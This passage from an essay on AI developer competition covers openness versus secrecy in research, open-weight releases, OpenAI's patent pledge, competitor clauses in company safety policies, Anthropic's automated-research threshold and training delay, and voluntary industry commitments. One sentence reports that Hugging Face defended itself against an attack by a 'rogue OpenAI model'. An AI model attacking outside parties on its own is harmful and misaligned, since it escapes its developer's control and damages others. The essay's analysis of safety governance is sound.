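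In the models by Han, Polborn, Abraham, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, no new developer can enter partway through. The papers do sometimes compare races of different sizes, but their results differ on the effect of adding a competitor. Gan finds that developers race harder when there are more of them, because each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it adds. Polborn finds that two is the worst number of developers if they would not accept an even gamble between winning and catastrophe. With more rivals, being slightly more reckless is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for the developer that caused it.

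In Polborn's model, the newcomer's preferences matter much more than the number of competitors. If an equally cautious third developer joins two cautious ones, the risk of catastrophe falls from 6.7% to 6.1%. If the newcomer values winning as much as it fears a catastrophe, the risk rises to 33%, and the two original developers become as reckless as the newcomer.

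## Publishing and open weights among AI developers

In Gan's model, frontier developers would slow down if they all published their findings immediately. For several years the leading AI laboratories came fairly close to publishing that freely. According to Chatham House, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI, observed in 2017 that they operated "with a high degree of openness". Like the Cornish engineers, they let their rivals read how they had built things.

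### From open papers to closed models

When OpenAI was founded as a non-profit in 2015, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. But on 2 January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI released the email years later to rebut a lawsuit by Elon Musk, according to TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*.

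OpenAI first held back a major model in February 2019, when it released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a program that writes coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave fear of malicious use as the reason. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse in that time.

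Some other laboratories copied OpenAI's caution, including the Allen Institute for AI, which released its own text generator in stages. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that they could. By August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI could not stop them, just as Szilard could not stop Joliot-Curie. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released the model.

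OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers at launch rather than offering it for download. From 2020 customers could send the model requests over the internet. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had done this because the service earned money for further research and let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the model.

By 2023 OpenAI was keeping its methods secret as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, but omits its size, hardware, data and training method. The stated reasons are "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

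Early in 2023 Google, which had published several hundred AI studies since 2019, told its researchers that they could publish papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes the change partly to a worry that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing.

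Companies still publish a good deal. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Since 2018, industry papers have tended to document their code, data and methods better than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge. The total number of papers grew tenfold over the decade, so the falling share need not mean that companies published less. The share also began to fall before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

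### Competition or safety

It is hard to tell from timing whether AI developers became secretive for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites observers who noticed that secrecy began just as models became economically useful. But a model that is more useful to customers is usually more useful to criminals too, so both reasons grew stronger together.

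What a company withholds, and for how long, is better evidence of its motives. A company worried about safety should hold back dangerous capabilities, share what it learns about making models safe, and lift its restrictions if the danger turns out to be small. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits this quite well. It had no product to protect at the time, it gave outside researchers access to study misuse, and it released the full model after finding little misuse.

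Competition explains Google's rules much better than safety does. Delaying publication of a finding until it is in a Google product does not make it less dangerous. The DeepMind rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in the company's products. Some weaknesses are dangerous to publicize, but a company concerned with safety would want other developers to know about many others. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that competition can discourage a company from publishing even safety research, because rivals could use the results.

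Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4, though he expected that to change. He also said it had been wrong to share research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful. His admission about competition is fairly credible, since a company criticized for secrecy has a strong incentive to stress safety instead.

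The safety case is stronger for keeping a model on the company's own computers than for keeping papers secret. OpenAI says that it and Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their work. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies. But the same control can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, said it had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an attack by a rogue OpenAI model. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

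### Why the norm of publishing gave way

In the ten-firm example, members stayed in a sharing group because exclusivity was worth little, they got access to the common pool, or buyers paid a premium for restraint. A rise in the value of exclusivity best explains the change among AI developers. In 2019 OpenAI had nothing to sell. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown that a language model could be a very successful product, and Google tightened its rules on publishing within months. The Wright brothers also became secretive once they saw something they could sell.

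Anyone could read published AI research, so a company that stopped publishing could still use other companies' work as long as they carried on. OpenAI, for example, used Google's Transformer and kept its own improvements secret. This access made the norm of publishing easy to abandon, but it doesn't explain when companies abandoned it, because they had kept publishing for years while they had the same access.

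Everyone loses something once most of the large contributors withdraw from open research. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, named the pullback in open research as one of the things slowing AI down. He was describing the more familiar effect of publishing, in which developers advance faster because they can build on each other's work. In Gan's model, publishing slows a race. Both effects could be real, and it is not obvious which is larger.

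The premium came mostly from researchers, who wanted to publish and could choose their employer. In his email, Sutskever treats openness as a way to recruit them. According to the data company Zeki, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder thinks the publication rules contributed, but Nolan also reports lucrative offers from rivals, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. Many researchers evidently value other things more than openness, though they may still value it.

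Customers seem to pay very little extra for openness. A study co-authored by Frank Nagle, summarized by MIT Sloan, found that closed models accounted for about 80% of use although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and soon caught up.

OpenAI and Google started this retreat, not outsiders. Both had followed the norm, and each defected when it had a product to protect. Outsiders had more influence on the other kind of openness, the release of models themselves.

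### Why companies give models away

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. Most of these releases leave out the training data and training code, so the developer keeps part of its know-how secret.

Once the weights are public, any company with enough computers can sell access to the model. Competition among these sellers pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A developer with a closed model then has to offer something clearly better or match the price. The Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (August 2026) reported tests in which a complex task cost $0.03 with V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These models are at opposite ends of the market, so the gap overstates what a customer would save on work of equal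 quality. But buyers can use both kinds of model, and some build products on the free ones. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* recounts that the American coding company Cursor admitted building its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

This pressure changed at least one company's policy. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the change to competition from successful open models. In the drug trade, by contrast, outsiders who used patents put those who refused them at a disadvantage.

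Companies can share their technology without sacrificing anything. The AI Now Institute's *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI* notes that IBM invested a billion dollars in the free operating system Linux because it feared Microsoft's dominance, and that Google gave away Android to compete with Apple. In its comment to the American government, OpenAI lists brand, recruiting and winning over developers as reasons to release weights. Open models bring the Chinese company Alibaba customers for its cloud business. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run the company's free Qwen models on their own machines also need to rent computers for larger jobs.

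Suppose a company has the fifth-best model on the market and would earn more from the cloud customers it gains by giving the model away than from selling access. It will release the weights. If its next model is the best available and would earn more from paid access, it will keep that one closed. The company has followed its own interest both times, so its earlier openness did not come from a norm of restraint. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has been frank about this. CB Insights' *Zuck goes after Apple* quotes him as saying the company would keep releasing models "as long as it's helping us".

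### Who releases weights in late 2026

The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closed. OpenAI and Google also release open ones, called gpt-oss and Gemma.

Meta has changed course on open models twice. It was the main American company releasing large open models until Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, then kept its new Muse Spark models closed. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg published an essay against concentrating AI in a few hands. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reports that he also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model. Three weeks later Meta launched version 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin,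 2026).

On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far and says it gave the model extra safety training and checked it against internal risk thresholds. Meta is again releasing the weights of large models, but it decides case by case.

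In the spring of 2026, Chinese companies appeared to be closing their best models. Alibaba had withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and of each leading model after that. In one week around the start of April it launched three closed models, and Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, announced a closed one. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* said the companies were doing this because they needed revenue and had far less money from investors than their American rivals. Thorbecke thought the shift to closed models would not spread, because open models had won Chinese companies customers and developers around the world.

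By the summer she looked closer to right. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, at the time the highest-ranked open model in the world, and Moonshot released its flagship, Kimi K3, in July. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, on 3 August and said it would publish the weights the following week. Alibaba also sells access to the model, charging customers outside China $2 per million units of text they send and $6 per million it produces. ChinaTalk's other examples of closed products, the video generators from ByteDance and Kuaishou, show that a Chinese company with a leading product may see no need to give it away.

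Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The Stanford analysis that The Decoder summarizes put the share at 17% for the year to August 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of revenue, because they are free and one developer may make thousands.

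Open releases also limit what an American company can achieve by withholding a model for safety. Thorbecke put open models about six months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, withholding a dangerous capability mostly gives people time to prepare for it, much as it did with GPT-2. Governments have done little to address this. The Straits Times, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reports that the Trump administration told developers in August it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests.

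### A pledge about patents

OpenAI said in 2015 that it would share any patents with the world. By August 2024 it had nine US patents, according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024). It had paid to speed up the applications, and some took only nine or ten months. IPKat guessed that the company wanted to enforce the patents or use them in bargaining.

That October OpenAI published a pledge to "only use our patents defensively". The pledge holds only if the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users" (OpenAI, *Our approach to patents*, 2025). The last condition is so loose that OpenAI could argue that a rival breaks it by taking its customers. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by patent lawyers at MBHB, argues that the exceptions leave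 little of the promise. Crouch (2024), a patent scholar, suspects that it is mostly public relations.

The pledge also leaves out the legal protections that matter most to an AI company. Law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Moderna's pledge had much the same gap. A company that does not publish how it trains its models gives up little by promising not to sue over patents.

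No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's pledge. The nearest precedent is Moderna's dispute with Pfizer and BioNTech, which *OpenAI's patent pledge* describes as the first time a court analysed whether such a promise is enforceable. Moderna had announced the date on which its promise narrowed, but OpenAI's pledge has no end date and does not specify who decides whether someone has caused harm.

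## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Like OpenAI's patent pledge, AI developers' safety policies come with conditions. In these public documents, companies explain how they will handle dangerous models. A competitor clause is the passage that changes a company's duties depending on what its rivals do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest history. The first version took effect in September 2023, according to Anthropic's online version list (2026), and the ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. The first version dealt with rivals in an emergency exception, but by the ninth they had become the main reason for the policy's design.

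### From an emergency exception to a footnote

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) consisted largely of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help somebody build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

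Anthropic's commitment was close to unilateral. The exception was for an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. A commercial rival that was merely careless would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions if AI could help prevent the catastrophe, but it would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as it could.

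In a footnote to version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its own safety requirements if another developer put the world at serious risk by reaching, or being about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then be adding little to the existing danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the U.S. government to regulate.

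The summary in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below acceptable levels. The sentence describing this commitment does not mention rivals.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, thorough logs of its AI development, tests of how its models behave, and public reports on the risks. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that not even a leading state or the developer's own chief executive could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe.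 Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

Its main argument is much like Polborn's. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also describes practical difficulties. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build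 some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Even without rivals, a company would struggle to tell whether its model was dangerous or to defend it against a leading intelligence service. But rivals affect how much security a company needs. Anthropic recommends protection against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and says its members would not need to treat each other as threats. An outsider therefore makes restraint more expensive for the members even if it never overtakes them.

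### Appendix A

Version 3.0 also introduced an appendix of conditional commitments. They use the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.4 they are as follows:

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
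| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | Meet or exceed their overall risk reduction as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

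The duty to delay lasts only as long as the company's lead, like the leader's pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Anthropic is three months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, it must wait three months and may then resume with only half the safety work done.

None of the three scenarios requires a delay when a capable rival has weak safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models. If all three competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them and delay until it does. If one of the three has weak safeguards, that requirement no longer applies, even though the other two are as careful as before. Anthropic might still have to try to copy a particular safeguard from one of them, but it would not have to delay until it succeeded.

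Anthropic may still pause in that case. It made this explicit in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers asked for clearer language. Version 3.4 adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic could have paused without this language, so its practical value is mainly that nobody can cite the policy as a reason not to pause.

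The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when it does not know what its rivals are doing. Under version 2, it had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that another developer was behaving dangerously. Under Appendix A, it has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Such cases are likely to be common because developers keep their best models and security arrangements private.

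Anthropic must justify going ahead if it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but argues that its particular models add little to that risk. It must publish a report on what it knows about competitors, how that affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, must both approve the report.

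That procedure is more demanding than the one in the old footnote, but all the decision-makers belong to Anthropic's own system of governance. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. His source is the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

### The dispute over version 3.0

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He thinks this makes it harder for AI companies to trust each other and for governments to trust them. If Anthropic drops a promise because it has become inconvenient, its next promise will do less to persuade a rival to hold back, and its competitors' promises may become less persuasive too.

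He also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. Anthropic defends itself in a similar way, saying it chose to acknowledge the problem before reaching the higher levels instead of defining the safeguards for those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. With loose definitions, a company could have claimed a perfect record without making its models any safer.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the new version. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky had hoped that politicians who wanted to regulate AI would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum, and that these practices would do at least some good if politicians did not act. On this view, a safeguard that companies already use can influence the law even if none of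 them has promised unconditionally to keep it.

This is a reasonable defence of publishing safety practices, but it does not fully answer the complaint about reliance. People who joined Anthropic, or defended it to others, because it had promised to stop if necessary were relying on the promise itself, not on its effect on legislation. Karnofsky better explains why Anthropic should have made a different promise in 2023 than what the company owes to people who believed the original one.

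Another dispute is over how much the new text binds the company. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time and most of it depends on what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic partly agrees, calling the targets in its safety roadmap public goals that it will grade itself on. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching its planned security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Goals like these can make a company do work it might otherwise put off, but they are much easier to keep than a promise to stop.

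Anthropic has also accepted some outside review before its policy required any. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. Outside reviewers cannot order a pause, but they can embarrass a company by publicly criticizing its weak arguments.

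Mowshowitz also cites Peter Wildeford, another writer on AI, who argues that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if it does not follow the rules it recommends for everyone, at least while it leads. Appendix A requires something close to those rules while Anthropic is clearly in the lead. But AI companies are seldom far enough apart for anyone to have clear evidence of a lead.

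The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They included the loss of the unilateral commitments and a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic had written to comply with the law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money or slowed it down, including the delay of its Mythos model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that this delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that gives up part of its lead without any agreement is showing real restraint, but rivals cannot tell from past restraint what it will do next time, as they could from a credible commitment.

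Amodei's broader defence is that a responsible company near the front can make others behave better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice, he says, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. American drug makers got a similar reward for restraint from physicians. Amodei acknowledges that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that trying to lead also speeds up the field.

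Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can also set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes, and that racing to the front encourages everyone else to race. He also worries that applicants will name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The best evidence for Amodei's view is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, although they might have done so anyway as governments took more interest in AI.

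### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a case that Appendix A leaves out, in which another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

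Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI is at 8, and a careless rival reaches the same capability with safeguards at 2. If OpenAI's other conditions are met, it could drop to 3, and so could a second careful company with the same clause. The clause stops both from going below the rival, but the rival's score still determines how far they can drop. If OpenAI took the condition about overall risk seriously, it might not be able to drop nearly so far, because a second poorly guarded system would usually give criminals another way in.

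The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer used them. It adds that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones. Anthropic made the same argument a year later, but with a list of scenarios. Google DeepMind's version is vaguer because it doesn't specify which rival would have to do what before the company changed course.

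Both companies can revise these documents, as Anthropic has, so later editions may differ. As written, OpenAI's text had the clearest conditions for lowering safeguards. Anthropic's appendix is more specific about when a company must slow down, but it doesn't require a company facing a careless rival to delay or to keep a minimum level of safeguards.

### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. Under version 3.4, a company can meet it in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without such help. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for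 much of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic only has to expect such a doubling, not observe it.

Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. If more computing power and better algorithms would normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it 81 times as effective. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double that rate.

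Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met under this narrower wording, although a company that can redefine its own threshold could do so to avoid meeting it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's disclosures to investors changed. In its share prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 9 November it published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold on its own. The next day it told investors that the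 company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

On 5 November, METR had published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate was just under a doubling, and the interval included values that would clearly fail the policy's test and values that would clearly pass it.

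The experts disagreed about the timing. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought by November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

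Anthropic kept METR from publishing much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but without the evidence, outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to hold back, cannot check whether or when Anthropic met its own test.

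### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this level are its existing plans for its own security projects, logs, tests and reports. The much stricter argument for safety is part of its recommendations for the industry. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would probably have had to strengthen its safeguards, pause, or openly rely on the footnote about rivals. The rewrite of the policy removed that choice nine months before Anthropic would have faced it.

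Appendix A could still have required a delay, but its scenarios begin with a highly capable model, while Anthropic's finding was about its pace of progress and models it had not yet built. If Anthropic will imminently develop such a model, the next question is whether any competitor soon will too. Amodei wrote at the end of November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has said that it aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but that public target is not clear evidence that OpenAI won't reach Anthropic's threshold sooner.

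Anthropic also seems unable to establish the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures, because it would need strong evidence about every one of them. It does not appear to have announced that any part of Appendix A applied. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the threshold finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy.

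Anthropic may also change the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Anthropic must publish its next risk report by February 2027, six months after the last, and the report must discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold. If the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the omitted parts and publish an opinion.

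### A delay that the policy did not require

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph from his essay that gives the reason as a higher standard of security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). The quoted paragraph does not mention Appendix A or the threshold. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, but Anthropic had not waited for OpenAI or anyone else to delay too.

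The threshold finding cannot have prompted the original decision to delay. Tech Trenches notes that two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met, the prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed it among the risks to investors. The decision is therefore an example of the cautious action the policy permits in cases it does not cover.

If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is three months, six weeks is half of it. But outsiders didn't know the original start date and can't see when training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and moved on to refining the results. The timing makes this possible, since METR's report describes three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement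 this public.

Roger Dearnaley, also commenting there, explains why a company might slow down briefly but refuse to stop alone. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would lower the odds by stopping. But a delay short enough to keep it level with its rivals could raise the chance above 80%. The argument depends on Anthropic being the safer developer, which every developer may believe about itself.

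Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that the market rewards restraint.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to resume training. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. By then a rival may have used the extra time to catch up, and a second delay would put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage than the first.

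## Joint pledges by AI companies and those who stay outside

When Anthropic put off its training run, no rival had promised to wait too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought they might soon have to slow down, but that none could risk doing it alone. If the developers are in something like the coordination game, a joint pledge can reduce their doubts about each other. It can also set a common standard, so companies don't have to guess whether a rival means the same thing by "strong safeguards".

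The four main pledges that AI companies have signed since 2023 carry no penalties for breaking them. They deal mostly with testing, security and disclosure, and none limits the overall pace of AI development.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, guarding model weights against theft and labeling AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024.

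The July version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it required nothing of a company slightly behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored 16 companies using evidence each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%.

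The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The companies that signed first also scored 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the promise may have changed their behaviour less than one would infer from the scores.

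Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many passed only because they made no such products. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, so a zero does not prove that its weights were easy to steal. Companies have less reason to keep quiet about rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because such rewards attract reports only if people know about them. The average there was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

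Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. The study measures what companies disclosed, but it cannot show what they would have done without the commitments. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies that want to sell models would do that anyway.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

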